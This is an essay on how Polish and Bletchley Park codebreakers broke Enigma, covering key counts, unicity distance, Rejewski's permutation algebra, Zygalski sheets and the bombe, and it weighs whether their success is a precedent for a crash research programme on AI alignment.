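# Bletchley Park's codebreaking as a precedent for crash research on AI alignment

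## The ciphers, the codebreakers and why a decrypt could be checked

Bletchley Park is a Victorian mansion beside the railway junction that linked London, Oxford and Cambridge. From 1939 to 1945 it was the headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), the British organisation that read foreign ciphers. Copeland's *Enigma* describes GC&CS as tiny and ill prepared for war. About thirty people, including the Cambridge logician Alan Turing, gathered at Bletchley Park in the days after Britain declared war on Germany. By 1942 the staff were deciphering about 39,000 messages a month from Enigma, the German forces' main cipher machine, and by 1945 Bletchley Park employed almost 9,000 people. The historian Harry Hinsley estimated that breaking Enigma may have shortened the war in Europe by about two years, though nobody can test such an estimate.

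Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including where nobody can watch or correct it. Some people hope that a crash programme with enough fast researchers, many of them perhaps AI agents that propose, run and report experiments themselves, could fit decades of alignment work into a few years. They cite past crash programmes as evidence, and Bletchley Park looks like a good case for them because a handful of people began the work, thousands carried it on, and they kept it going against an opponent who kept changing the problem. No author seems to have worked through the comparison at length. Its strength depends largely on what sort of problem the codebreakers had and how they knew when they had solved it.

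### One letter through Enigma

The Berlin engineer Arthur Scherbius designed Enigma, which went on commercial sale in 1923. The German navy adopted it in 1926, the army in 1928 and the air force in 1935. It ran on a battery and looked like an old-fashioned typewriter but printed nothing. A lampboard behind its twenty-six keys had one bulb for each letter. The operator typed his message, an assistant wrote down which bulbs lit, and a radio operator sent the resulting letters in Morse.

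When the operator presses O, the right-hand one of three wheels (also called rotors) turns by one of its twenty-six positions. Current then runs from the key to the plugboard, a panel at the front of the machine where short cables join letters in pairs. In the example that Copeland draws, a cable joins O to N, so the current enters the wheels at N. Inside each wheel, twenty-six wires link the contacts on one face to those on the other in a scrambled order. The current passes through all three wheels from right to left. It then reaches the reflector, a fixed part with contacts on only one face, which thirteen wires join in pairs. The reflector sends the current back through the three wheels by a different route, and it comes out at Y. A second cable joins Y to Q, so the bulb for Q lights.

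When the operator presses O again, the right-hand wheel moves, so the current takes a new path and usually lights a different letter. Eight presses of O might give Q M P W A J Y R. After a certain number of presses, a notch on the right-hand wheel makes the middle wheel turn as well, and the middle wheel eventually turns the left-hand one in the same way.

A little algebra brings out two properties that matter later. Write P for the plugboard, W for the passage through the wheels and U for the reflector. The substitution that the machine makes at any one moment is then

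E = P⁻¹ W⁻¹ U W P,

reading from right to left. This is the reflector's own substitution with the letters relabelled. Since U swaps the twenty-six letters in thirteen pairs, E does so too. One consequence is that the machine is reversible: at the setting where O gives Q, Q gives O, so a receiver with an identical machine in the identical state only has to type the cipher text to see the message. The other is that no letter ever becomes itself. W changes with every press of a key, while P stays the same for the whole message.

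Sender and receiver had to set their machines identically. Printed tables, each covering a month, gave every user of a network the daily key. The key specified which wheels to use and in what order, which letters to join on the plugboard, and where to fix the ring, a lettered band around each wheel that carried the wheel's notch. The sender then chose the wheels' starting positions for each message and had to tell the receiver what they were.

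From the autumn of 1938 until May 1940, army and air force operators did this by picking two groups of three letters, such as VAK and RBG. The operator sent VAK unencrypted, turned his wheels to VAK and typed RBG twice, to guard against poor radio reception. The six letters that lit up, say PRUKAC, formed the indicator, which he sent at the start of the message. Then he turned his wheels to RBG and typed the text. The receiver set his wheels to VAK, typed PRUKAC, saw RBGRBG light up and turned his wheels to RBG.

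Anyone else who recovered the daily key could follow the same procedure. Breaking one message a day on a network was therefore enough to read all the others, often hundreds of them (Ostwald and Weierud, 2017, *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts*).

Bletchley's other main target was Tunny, its name for the Lorenz SZ40 and SZ42 machines, which enciphered teleprinter messages. A Tunny machine produced a stream of characters, called key, and added it to the message one character at a time. The receiver's machine produced the same stream and removed it to recover the message.

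### Counting the keys

The German forces trusted Enigma partly because there were so many ways to set it up. Take the common wartime case of three wheels out of a box of five, with ten cables on the plugboard. The operator has five choices for the first wheel, four for the next and three for the last, which makes 60 wheel orders. Three wheels with twenty-six positions each give 26³, or 17,576, starting positions. For the plugboard, there are 230,230 ways to pick the twenty letters that get a cable. The first of those letters can go with any of nineteen partners, the next free letter with any of seventeen, and so on down to one, which comes to 654,729,075 ways of pairing them. The plugboard alone therefore allows 150,738,274,937,250 arrangements. Altogether:

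60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ ≈ 2⁶⁷.

To pick out one key among so many takes 67 bits of information, the equivalent of 67 answers of yes or no.

Other counts are higher because they also include ring positions. *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* (Miller, 2019), a brochure from the American National Security Agency, adds the 676 positions of the two rings that affect how the wheels step, and gets about 10²³ keys, or 77 bits. Ostwald and Weierud, who break surviving wartime messages by computer, settle on 72 bits, since in a short message the left-hand wheel seldom moves and the middle ring then makes no difference. All these counts assume that the wiring of the wheels and reflector is known. Miller calculates that allowing for every possible wiring, and for any number of cables, would give about 3 × 10¹¹⁴ configurations.

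### Why a wrong key almost never gives German

The Caesar cipher, which is much simpler, shows the principle. The sender shifts every letter by the same number of places, so there are only twenty-six keys and a codebreaker can try them all. The lecture notes *Dichte und Redundanz einer Sprache* do this for the cipher text FDHVDU, and each further letter can rule out more wrong keys. After one letter every key is still possible, because any letter can begin a word. After two or three, most of the candidates (ecg, dbf, bzd) no longer look like the start of a word. After four, only one is at all likely to remain, and it goes on to spell "caesar".

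The more predictable a language is, the faster wrong keys can be ruled out. If all twenty-six letters were equally likely and independent of one another, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Letters in real German carry much less, and the difference is the redundancy of the language. The engineer Karl Küpfmüller estimated it in 1954, and LNTwww's *Natural Discrete Sources* describes his method. Accounting for the unequal frequencies of single letters (E makes up 16.7 per cent of German text, X 0.02 per cent) lowers the figure to 4.1 bits. Syllable frequencies lower it to 2.8 and word frequencies to about 2. Küpfmüller extended the curve through these three points to longer stretches of text and arrived at 1.6. He then had readers guess each word of a text from the words before it, and they got about 22 per cent right. After a similar trial with syllables, he settled on 1.51 bits a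 letter, which leaves a redundancy of about 3.2 bits.

This number is uncertain because other curves fit three points just as well, and LNTwww draws some of them. But other estimates are close. *Dichte und Redundanz einer Sprache* gives 3.3 for German, and Ostwald and Weierud use 3.1 for German army messages, which had their own abbreviations and spellings.

With the redundancy D in hand, one can estimate how many keys will turn a cipher text into something meaningful by accident. For h keys and a text of r letters, Pommerening, in *Unicity Distance*, derives the expected number as

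h × 2^(−rD).

This falls to one when r equals log₂ h divided by D. Cryptographers call that length the unicity distance, an idea that goes back to Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. For Enigma it is 67 / 3.2, or about 21 letters. Ostwald and Weierud, with their larger key and slightly lower redundancy, get 23, and Miller's count would give 24. The disagreement over ring positions therefore changes the unicity distance by only about three letters, even though the key counts differ by a very large factor.

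A message of 100 letters is a fair example, since the median length of the roughly 500 army messages that Ostwald and Weierud studied is 103. The chance that one particular wrong key turns 100 letters of cipher into meaningful German is 2⁻³²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹⁷. With 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys to try, the expected number of wrong keys that produce German is about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁷. Even if German had only 2 bits of redundancy a letter, that number would be around 10⁻⁴⁰.

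These exponents are rough, because the derivation treats all meaningful texts as equally likely, which is false for short ones. For the Caesar cipher it predicts that one and a half letters should be enough, but the worked example needed about four. Pommerening, in *Cryptological Applications*, calls unicity distance a very coarse measure that modern cryptologists hardly use. A coarse measure is adequate here because the margin is seventy-odd powers of ten.

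The estimate does not apply to wrong keys that are nearly right. If a codebreaker has the whole key right except for one missing cable, about 85 per cent of the letters still come out correctly, because the fault affects only two letters of the alphabet on the way in and two on the way out. This is hardly a problem, since he can see that he is reading damaged German and repair the key.

All this made reading a decrypt a decisive check, meaning an easy test that a correct answer passes and a wrong one almost never does. Someone set up a replica Enigma, typed in a line of cipher and looked at what came out. If there was any doubt, they could check that the same daily key also decrypted the network's other messages from that day.

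The check fails on very short messages. Ostwald and Weierud regard an isolated message of fewer than 20 letters as practically unbreakable, and garbles from bad reception made real messages even harder to break. Their program scores each candidate text by how well its three-letter sequences match those of German army texts. For one 27-letter message, it found the correct plain text, "Wo Roem Eins Berta Staffel Frage", but discarded it because some wrong keys had produced gibberish with a higher score. A person who knew the army's vocabulary would have recognized the right line at once, and Ostwald and Weierud propose adding a stage that looks for such words.

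The arithmetic also shows the weakness of a partial score. Suppose a codebreaker tested his candidate decrypts only for the right frequencies of single letters. That test uses 4.7 − 4.1 = 0.6 bits of redundancy per letter, or 60 bits over a message of 100 letters, while the key has 67 bits. By the same rough formula, more than a hundred wrong keys would pass. The certainty comes from someone reading the text as German, using everything they know about words and what soldiers write to each other.

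### Finding a key, and knowing what it is worth

Being able to recognise a correct decrypt did not make the cipher easy to break. Early in 1939 British codebreakers could have recognised a German army decrypt as well as they could in 1945, but they had never produced one from the plugboard Enigma. A clerk testing one key a second would have needed about five trillion years to try them all.

The search was possible because the machine had structure and people made mistakes in using it. The plugboard accounts for 47 of the 67 bits. There are only 1,054,560 combinations of wheel order and starting position, which the same clerk could get through in twelve days. A method that dealt with the wheels and the plugboard separately would therefore turn a hopeless search into a long one. Present-day programs work similarly. They try every position of the wheels with the plugboard empty, which is already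 correct for the six letters that had no cable. They then add trial cables one by one, keeping each that makes the text look more like language. This works because a partly correct key gives a partly better text. On very short messages, or with many wrong cables, the improvement can't be distinguished from chance.

Bletchley Park had no such computers, and its intermediate tests often gave only probable answers. A codebreaker might guess that a certain phrase appeared at a certain place in a message, and be wrong. The bombe, an electromechanical machine, searched for settings consistent with such a guess, but most of the settings it stopped at were false. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024) explains that a second operator tried each one on a checking machine and passed the result to a cryptanalyst. The codebreakers could use weak tests along the way because the final test was easy and nearly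 certain. A wrong guess wasted hours of scarce machine time, but it was caught before it could mislead anyone about what the Germans had written.

No machine could determine whether a message was worth breaking. Some of the messages that Ostwald and Weierud decrypted say only that the morning report is cancelled. In another, of 13 July 1941, an SS division reports that it cannot get into its quarters because two other divisions are in the way. They believe that this message belonged to the key of the army's eastern supply network, which Bletchley first broke in January 1942. In their simulation of a bombe, a guess at one repeated word recovers the plugboard within seconds. They do not know why Bletchley took so long, but suggest that the amount of traffic, its expected value and the shortage of free bombes may all have played a part. If so, somebody had to judge the value of messages that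 nobody had yet read, and a mistake in that judgement would not have produced gibberish, as a wrong key would.

### What the crash-research argument needs

A crash programme buys more attempts in less time. How much that is worth depends on what happens to the failed attempts. Suppose that a share p of all attempts are right, and that a share f of the wrong ones pass whatever test there is. Among the results that pass, the share that are right is

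p / (p + (1 − p) f).

The share of passing results that are right does not depend on the number of attempts. For an Enigma message of ordinary length, a wrong attempt is so unlikely to pass the test that a result which passes is right, however rare right attempts are. More people and machines therefore bring the answer sooner. Suppose instead that one attempt in a thousand is right and the test passes one wrong attempt in a hundred. About ten wrong results then pass for every right one. Ten times the staff would produce ten times as many right results, but the ratio of wrong to right would stay the same.

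Alignment researchers can score some things, such as how often a system deceives a user in a set of staged situations. Such a score is a proxy measure, a quantity that researchers can compute and hope will track the property they care about. The trigram count was a proxy for whether a text was German, and anyone who read German could see when it was wrong. Alignment researchers care about, among other things, what an AI system will do when nobody can watch or correct it, and competent judges may disagree about that even after seeing all the results.

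Crash research on alignment could still help, because a large staff can spend part of its effort on better tests, and several weak tests that fail independently can combine into a strong one. The codebreakers also spent much of the war on stages where they had only probabilities to go on. The strength of the precedent depends on how much of their success came from numbers and speed, and how much from being able to check that the final decrypt was readable German. If most of it came from that check, the precedent supports a crash effort on alignment only to the extent that researchers can build an equivalent test.

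## The Polish solution of Enigma, 1932 to 1939

When Britain declared war in September 1939, three mathematicians at the Polish Cipher Bureau in Warsaw had spent more than six years reading German Enigma messages. According to the bureau's own statistics from early 1938, which Copeland cites, it could decode about 75 per cent of intercepted Enigma traffic. GC&CS could not yet read any German army Enigma messages.

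The bureau's first attempts had failed. The German army began sending machine-enciphered messages by radio in July 1928, and the following winter the bureau ran a cryptology course at Poznań for mathematics students fluent in German. On 1 September 1932 it hired three of them, Marian Rejewski, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki. Rejewski soon got a room to himself, a commercial Enigma with no plugboard, and several dozen intercepted messages a day. *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* (Welchman, 1986) tells the story from Rejewski's recollections. Welchman was a Cambridge mathematician who had built up Hut 6, the Bletchley Park section that broke army and air force Enigma.

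### Six letters at the start of each message

In 1932 a German operator chose three letters as the setting for his message and typed them twice. Operators still did this in 1939, but by then they also chose the wheel position at which they typed the letters. In 1932 that position came from the printed table, so everyone on a network used the same one all day. The six letters of every indicator that day therefore came from the same six successive states of the machine. Rejewski called the substitutions that the machine made in those states A, B, C, D, E and F. Each consists of thirteen swaps, like every Enigma substitution.

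He could not see A or D directly, but he could work out the effect of doing A and then D, which he wrote AD. Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, gives the indicator dmq vbn as an example. The operator typed the same unknown letter first and fourth. A turned it into d, and D turned it into v. Since A only swaps letters, it also turns d back into the unknown letter, so A followed by D takes d to v. Two more indicators from that day, von puy and puc fmq, show that AD takes v to p and p to f. Some sixty to eighty messages were enough to cover the whole alphabet, and the chains then closed into cycles:

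AD = (dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)

The cycle lengths here are 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1. On the same day BE had lengths 9, 9, 3, 3, 1 and 1, and CF had two cycles of 13.

The cycle lengths always come in equal pairs, and an alphabet of eight letters shows why. Let A swap a with b, c with d, e with f, and g with h. Let D swap b with c, d with e, f with a, and g with h. Applying A and then D takes a through b to c, c through d to e, and e through f back to a, which gives the cycle (ace). The other letters give (bfd), (g) and (h), so the lengths are 3, 3, 1 and 1. The cycles (ace) and (bfd) are partners because A swaps the letters of one with the letters of the other. Reading (bfd) backwards from b gives b, d, f, which are the letters A swaps with a, c and e.

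If a plugboard cable connects a and g, the two letters swap places throughout A and D, and the cycles become (gce), (bfd), (a) and (h). The lengths are still 3, 3, 1 and 1. The same holds for any number of cables, because the plugboard only relabels letters. The plugboard supplied 47 of the 67 bits in an Enigma key, but the cycle lengths depend only on the wheels.

### From the cycles to the wiring

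Rejewski next had to split each product into its two parts. A pair of cycles of length n can be lined up in n ways, so the day above has 20 × 27 × 13 = 7,020 possible solutions. He chose among them by guessing what lazy operators had typed. *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* (F.L.C., 2005) works through the whole day. The indicator syx scw had turned up five times, and Rejewski guessed that it stood for aaa. If so, C swaps a with x, which fixes how the two cycles of CF line up and gives the other twelve swaps of C. Another repeated indicator, sjm spo, then had to stand for a?c, which he took to be abc. A third came out as ?bb, presumably bbb. A wrong first guess would probably not have produced such patterns in other indicators. He could now recover the setting of every message sent that day, but he still could not read the messages themselves.

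The wiring of the wheels came from a set of equations. Let N stand for the right-hand wheel, T for a turn of one place, Q for everything to the left of that wheel, and P, as before, for the plugboard. The other two wheels usually stay still over six letters, so Q is constant. Reading from left to right this time, in the order in which the current flows,

A = P T N T⁻¹ Q T N⁻¹ T⁻¹ P⁻¹.

The equations for B to F have T², T³ and so on in place of T. The six equations have three unknowns, P, N and Q. Rejewski says he never found out whether the equations can be solved without further information.

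On 9 December 1932 his superiors handed him some. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a German who worked in his own army's cipher branch, had sold documents to French intelligence, and the French had passed them to Warsaw. There were two sets of instructions and the tables of daily keys for September and October 1932. With these P was known, and Rejewski could remove it from the equations, along with the outer turns. That left six substitutions, K₁ to K₆, where K₁ = N T⁻¹QT N⁻¹, K₂ = N T⁻²QT² N⁻¹, and so on. Multiplying neighbours together allowed him to eliminate Q:

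K₂K₃ = H⁻¹ (K₁K₂) H, where H = N T N⁻¹.

In words, K₂K₃ is K₁K₂ with its letters relabelled by H, so the two products have the same cycle lengths. Every way of writing the cycles of one under those of the other gives a candidate for H. On the day that F.L.C. works through, each product had two cycles of 13, which allows 2 × 13 × 13 = 338 candidates. The products K₂K₃ and K₃K₄ give a second list, and only one H is on both. H is the alphabet relabelled by N, so lining it up with the alphabet gives the wiring of the wheel, apart from an unknown rotation of one face against the other. Rejewski settled such details using sample messages that the German documents gave with their plain text and key.

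This work nearly failed because of a wrong assumption about the wiring. The formula for A leaves out the fixed wiring between the plugboard and the wheels, which Rejewski at first assumed to be the same as on the commercial machine, where it followed the keyboard order (Q, W, E, R, T, Z, U and so on). He got nowhere and came close to giving up. Around the new year he tried alphabetical order, and it worked first time. He could check his reasoning well before he had any German to read, because K₁K₂, K₂K₃ and K₃K₄ must all have the same cycle lengths, and a wrong assumption about the wiring would normally spoil the match.

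Rejewski later called the French material the "decisive factor" in his solution. The documents supplied sample messages and plugboard settings for two months that, by luck, fell in different quarters of the year. The Germans then changed the order of the wheels only once a quarter, so Rejewski could solve two different wheels in the right-hand position, after which the third wheel and the reflector were fairly easy. He also saw a possible method that did not rely on the supplied settings. Two days with the same wheel positions but different plugboards would have made the equations solvable, and with 105,456 possible positions, about 380 days of traffic give an even chance of such a pair. The work after that would have been long, and he claimed only that the method existed in theory. French intelligence had also offered documents from Schmidt to the British in 1931, and Copeland reports that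 the British are said to have shown little interest and declined to share the cost.

### The catalogue, the sheets and the bomba

The Poles knew how the machine worked, but they still had to recover the keys for each network every day. They were doing so by January 1933. Their first method used pencil and paper and relied on the fourteen letters that had no plugboard cable at the time, and on the many messages that began with ANX. A Warsaw factory built copies of the military Enigma, and half a dozen clerks typed the messages into them.

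In October 1936 the Germans went from six plugboard cables to between five and eight, which made this method harder to apply. The team went back to the cycle lengths, which did not depend on the plugboard. If they listed the lengths for every wheel order and position, they could look up each day's pattern to find the order and position in use. To compile the list, Rejewski designed the cyclometer, which joined two sets of Enigma wheels with the right-hand wheels three places apart. When the operator switched on the current at one letter, lamps lit for all the letters in that letter's cycle and its partner cycle, and he counted them. The catalogue had 105,456 cards, one for each of the 17,576 positions in each of the six wheel orders. Once it was ready, finding a daily key usually took ten to twenty minutes. The Germans fitted a new reflector in November 1937, soon after the team had finished.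 Since Rejewski says that the catalogue served until September 1938, the team must have compiled it again.

The catalogue depended on German operators enciphering all of a day's message settings at the same position. From 15 September 1938, each operator instead chose his own position for each message and sent it in clear, so the Poles could no longer assemble AD, BE and CF from a day's traffic. But operators still typed the setting twice, and within weeks the team had two new methods that needed only this repetition.

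Both used indicators in which a letter repeats after three places, such as WAHWIK. If the first and fourth letters are the same, AD at that position must contain cycles of length one, and only about 40 per cent of positions have them. Zygalski made a sheet of paper for each position of the left-hand wheel and cut a hole for each position of the other two at which such cycles occur. Operators sent their chosen positions openly, but the codebreakers did not know the ring settings, so they knew only how far apart the positions of different messages were. They stacked the sheets, shifted by those distances, and light coming through the whole stack marked a ring position that fitted every message. Each extra message left about 40 per cent of the wrong candidates, so by a rough calculation thirteen suitable messages would cut 105,456 candidates to about one.

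Rejewski designed the bomba to solve the same problem. It needed three indicators from one day in which the same letter repeated, in the first and fourth places of one, the second and fifth of another, and the third and sixth of the last, as W does in WAHWIK, DWJMWR and RAWKTW. A motor drove the machine's six Enigmas, linked in three pairs, through all 17,576 positions in about two hours. Copeland puts the same work at 200 hours for a person. The machine stopped wherever W could have produced all three repeats. Six of these machines, one for each wheel order, were running by mid-November 1938.

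Unlike the sheets, the bomba worked only if the repeated letter had no cable. When the Germans used five to eight cables, any one letter had a 38 to 62 per cent chance of having no cable. From January 1939 they used seven to ten, which reduced the chance to between 23 and 46 per cent. Welchman thinks historians have made far too much of the bomba, which was useful for about six weeks.

### Ten times the work

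On 15 December 1938 the Germans brought in two more wheels. They had issued these in 1936 to keep in reserve until war was near, and there was no sign that they suspected Enigma had been broken. The Poles had to find the wiring of both wheels, and a German mistake let them do it quickly. The Nazi party's intelligence service had started using the new wheels but had not yet adopted the September procedure, so Rejewski's methods of 1932 still worked on its messages.

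With five wheels to choose from, there were sixty possible orders instead of six. The Poles' tools would all still have worked in principle. Using the sheets would have required only about three more suitable messages, since each message removes 60 per cent of the wrong candidates. But the method also required sixty series of 26 sheets, and the team had made two. They would have had to make another 1,508 sheets, cutting about a thousand holes in each with razor blades. They would also have needed 54 more bomby, and the factory could not copy the new wheels fast enough even for the existing machines.

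The Poles' access to army and air force messages collapsed. Copeland says they could read messages on one day in ten, which is how often the three old wheels would be in use together. Welchman says they succeeded only on the two wheel orders for which they had sheets, which would be one day in thirty. They could still read some of the party intelligence service's messages until it changed its procedure too, on 1 July 1939.

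### The meeting near Warsaw

On 25 July 1939, at Pyry, near Warsaw, the Poles showed French and British codebreakers everything they had on Enigma. Rejewski later said they did this because the political situation was worsening, not because of technical trouble. Alastair Denniston, the head of GC&CS, came with Dilly Knox, who led the British work on Enigma. Knox had worked on it since about 1936. By the middle of 1939 he could recover message settings by something like the Polish method, and he had planned his own version of Zygalski's sheets on photographic film, but he had never found the wiring of the wheels. His first question was how the plugboard connected to the wheels, and the Poles told him that the connections were in alphabetical order.

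A Polish copy of the machine reached London on 16 August. By January 1940 the British had made two complete sets of sheets, each covering all sixty wheel orders, which the Polish bureau had been unable to afford. They sent one set to the Polish team, who had escaped to France. On 17 January the Poles used it to break a key from the previous October, and Bletchley Park had its own first breaks at about the same time. A Polish list has 126 broken keys, nearly all from the next five months, but does not show who broke which. Rejewski later accepted that Bletchley had broken 83 per cent of them, which Welchman works out as 105 keys for Bletchley and 21 for the three Poles.

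Welchman maintains that without the handover, British work on Enigma might never have got going, and there would then have been no Ultra, the intelligence that came from the decrypts. His case is mostly about timing. The Polish machine gave him grounds to recruit in the autumn of 1939, and the decrypts of early 1940 won over the heads of army and air force intelligence. In May 1940, when the Germans stopped enciphering the setting twice and so made the sheets useless, a trained team was already there to find another method. He thinks that without the Poles, GC&CS would have gone on regarding Enigma as hopeless unless somebody captured a machine.

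Hinsley's official history put the loss at eight months, with the first bombe arriving in January 1941 instead of May 1940. Welchman calls this "utter nonsense" and notes that the same volume elsewhere dates the first bombe to August 1940. The official historians later replaced the appendix that contained the estimate. Copeland suggests that the British might instead have learned the wiring from several Enigmas they captured in Norway in May 1940. That would have been ten months after Pyry, in the same month that the Polish methods stopped working. The codebreakers would have had the machine, but no file of decrypts to show them what German messages usually said.

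However, Knox may have been only one guess away. Welchman himself suspects that Knox had the same French documents as Rejewski and lacked only the entry wiring, though he admits this is conjecture. Someone could have suggested to Knox at any time that the wiring was in alphabetical order. So I would not go as far as Welchman. A serious delay is very likely, but outright failure is much harder to establish.

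### What Bletchley Park started with

In September 1939 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had the wiring of all five wheels, a working copy of the machine and a method that needed only labour. They also knew that the cipher was breakable, because three Polish codebreakers had broken it. Welchman thought that the machine and this knowledge mattered more than any particular Polish technique. The crash programme on army and air force Enigma therefore began after the first solution, and its early success came from manufacturing sheets to a known design.

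One man found the first solution in about four months, using stolen settings, after his own bureau had failed. That should encourage anyone who hopes for a quick breakthrough on alignment, but it gives little reason to think a large team would help. Knox's long delay is better evidence for that. He had few colleagues, and a bigger group trying simple guesses about the entry wiring might well have found the right one, since the algebra would have confirmed it within hours.

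The closest equivalent in alignment to the Polish codebreakers would be a small group that had already made a method work on real systems and lacked only the staff and computers to apply it widely. A crash effort without such a method would first have to find one, as Rejewski did in 1932, and the rapid growth of Hut 6 is poor evidence of whether it could. Bletchley Park's work on Tunny, the Lorenz cipher, is better evidence because no ally had solved the machine first.

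## Army and air force Enigma and the bombe

At Pyry, Knox had remarked that the Germans might at any moment stop typing each message setting twice, and on 1 May 1940 the army and air force did. Their operators still sent a starting position such as VAK in clear, but the indicator now had only three letters, and the perforated sheets, which relied on the repetition, no longer worked. Copeland mentions one exception, the network Bletchley called Yellow, which served the campaign in Norway. Yellow kept the old procedure, so the sheets kept working against it until it closed down on 14 May.

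The codebreakers had prepared for the change. By 1 November 1939 they had ordered the bombe, a machine that could attack the text of a message as well as its indicator. Turing designed it, and Harold Keen of the British Tabulating Machine Company in Letchworth worked out how to build it. But the naval section seems to have had the first bombe to itself from March 1940, and Hut 6 got a share in the second only on 8 August. Until then Hut 6 depended on the habits of German operators.

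### A summer of guesses about operators

Some lazy operators took the starting position for their next message from whatever the wheels happened to show, or turned one wheel by a click or two. Suppose an operator sets his wheels to RBG and types 100 letters. The right-hand wheel goes round three times and then another 22 places, from G to C. The middle wheel moves three or four places, so the windows end up showing REC or RFC. If the operator's next message starts with REC in clear, a codebreaker who knows the length of the first message can count back and find that its setting was RBG or RAG. He then has a good guess at three letters of plain text, whose encipherment appears in the indicator. Many operators also chose settings that were easy to guess, such as neighbouring keys or part of a name, which helped codebreakers decide between the candidates. Bletchley Park called these slips "cillies".

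John Herivel, a young mathematician in Hut 6, thought about what an operator does when the key changes. The operator turns the ring on each wheel to the day's letter, puts the wheels in the machine and closes the lid. Unless he then spins the wheels, the letters in the windows will be close to the ring settings, and he will broadcast them if he uses them as the starting position of his first message. The codebreakers could learn nothing from one such message alone, because a careful operator's letters look the same. But if several operators on a network were lazy, their first starting positions of the day would bunch together around the ring setting. On a good day this method, known as the Herivel tip, cut 17,576 possible ring settings to a few dozen, and with some cillies to supply letters, the codebreakers could work through the sixty wheel orders by hand.

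Copeland dates the return of air force traffic to 20 May, less than three weeks after the change. *Turing's Treatise on Enigma* (Turing, 1999), written in 1940, apparently as a training manual, also describes using both tricks with the bombe. Cillies could supply letter pairs for the bombe to work on, and information about the rings ruled out some of the positions at which it stopped.

### Placing a crib

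The bombe's usual starting point was a crib, a piece of plaintext that the codebreakers believed matched a particular piece of ciphertext. Weather stations began their reports the same way every day. One station confirmed every evening that its beacons had burned as ordered. According to Carter's *The Turing Bombe*, radio operators tuning their sets often sent DASXISTXEINXABSTIMMSPRUQ ("this is a tuning message", with X for a space and Q for CH). The codebreakers had to read earlier traffic to learn such phrases, so the bombe depended on decrypts that the sheets and hand methods had already produced.

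Turing works with a crib that means "no additions to preliminary report":

```
position  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13
cipher    D  A  E  D  A  Q  O  Z  S  I  Q  M  M
crib      K  E  I  N  E  Z  U  S  A  E  T  Z  E

position 14 15 16 17 18 19 20 21 22 23 24 25
cipher    K  B  I  L  G  M  P  W  H  A  I  V
crib      Z  U  M  V  O  R  B  E  R  I  Q  T
```

Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself, so a placement of the crib must be wrong if any of its letters lines up with the same letter in the cipher text. No letters match in this placement. If the codebreaker slides the crib one place to the right, its second letter, E, lines up with the E in the cipher text, and he can reject that placement without a machine.

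This test is weak. A wrong placement has about one chance in 26 of a clash at each letter, so a crib of 25 letters survives with probability

(25/26)²⁵ ≈ 0.38.

The crib has 76 possible places in a 100-letter message, and about 28 of the 75 wrong ones would pass. The codebreakers therefore preferred phrases whose usual place they knew, such as the opening of a weather report.

### Following one loop

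The next step is to draw a diagram called a menu. It links two letters wherever one stands above the other in the crib, and each link is labelled with its position. In Turing's example, A and E are linked at positions 2 and 5, E and I at 3 and 10, and A and I at 23. These links form a small menu, while the main part of Turing's full menu has thirteen letters. He left out positions 16 to 19 because he assumed that the middle wheel had turned somewhere among them.

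The plugboard is the difficulty. A letter's partner is the letter a cable joins it to, or the letter itself if it has no cable. At position 2 the machine enciphers E as A, so the wheels turn E's partner into A's partner. They turn A's partner into I's partner at position 23, and I's partner back into E's partner at position 3. This loop must bring E's partner back to itself, whatever the cables are.

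Turing gives the substitutions that the wheels make at the correct setting, so anyone can try two candidates:

| Candidate for E's partner | A's partner (position 2) | I's partner (position 23) | E's partner again (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | H | S | L |
| X | N | B | U |

When L is tested as E's plugboard partner, it comes back as L, so L remains possible. X comes back as U, which would give E two partners, so X is wrong. Turing's first design connected replica Enigmas without plugboards in chains, one for each loop. The machine fed the same letter into every chain and stopped at any wheel position where every chain returned that letter. It could test only one candidate at a time, so it would have had to go through all 17,576 positions again for each of the other twenty-five.

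Turing then noticed that a false conclusion can be used to find others. If X implies U, then U is wrong too, and the machine can feed U back in to see what it implies. To do this, he wired the end of each chain back to the common start. With the loop through positions 2 and 5, a current that enters at X runs through W, O, F, K, P, S and D before it returns to X. Each of these letters also passes through the loop at positions 3 and 10, which brings the total to 23. The loop in the table adds J and Y, so the current reaches every letter except L, the right one.

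At a wrong setting, E usually has no consistent partner, and with enough loops the current reaches all twenty-six letters. The machine therefore stopped if at least one letter had no current, and otherwise moved on to the next position. Testing each position took about a tenth of a second.

Before anyone had this idea, the codebreakers had asked electrical engineers at Pye, a Cambridge company, for a way to test all twenty-six candidates at once. The engineers planned a power supply with twenty-six phases and a special valve for each letter. Turing thought it would probably have worked after a few more months, though he admitted that the codebreakers had given the engineers "rather less than the essentials" of the problem. More engineers might have finished the device sooner, but the better solution came from someone who understood the logic the machine had to carry out.

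### What Welchman added

Turing's first design needed menus with about three loops, and Carter says only a small proportion of messages supplied such menus. Welchman found deductions that needed no loop, based on the fact that a plugboard cable pairing A with I also pairs I with A.

Suppose that E's partner is W. At position 2 the wheels turn W into I, so A's partner is I, and I's partner must be A. But the letter I also faces E at position 10, where the wheels turn A into Z, so E's partner would have to be Z as well as W. The two links produce this contradiction without forming a loop.

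Welchman's device, the diagonal board, did this with plain wire. It had 26 × 26 terminals, one for each letter with each possible partner. A wire joined each pair of terminals that stood for the same cable (A with partner I, and I with partner A), so current that reached one also reached the other. Welchman had wanted to make shorter cribs usable. Turing saw at once that the board would also solve the problem that had gone to Pye, and every later bombe had one.

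### How many wrong settings pass

For one wheel order there are 26³ positions of the wheels and 26 candidates for the partner of the chosen letter, which makes 26⁴, or 456,976, hypotheses. At a wrong setting, the letter that comes back round a loop is more or less random, so a hypothesis survives one loop with probability 1/26. If the menu has c independent loops, the expected number of wrong hypotheses that survive all of them is about

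26⁴ × 26⁻ᶜ = 26⁴⁻ᶜ.

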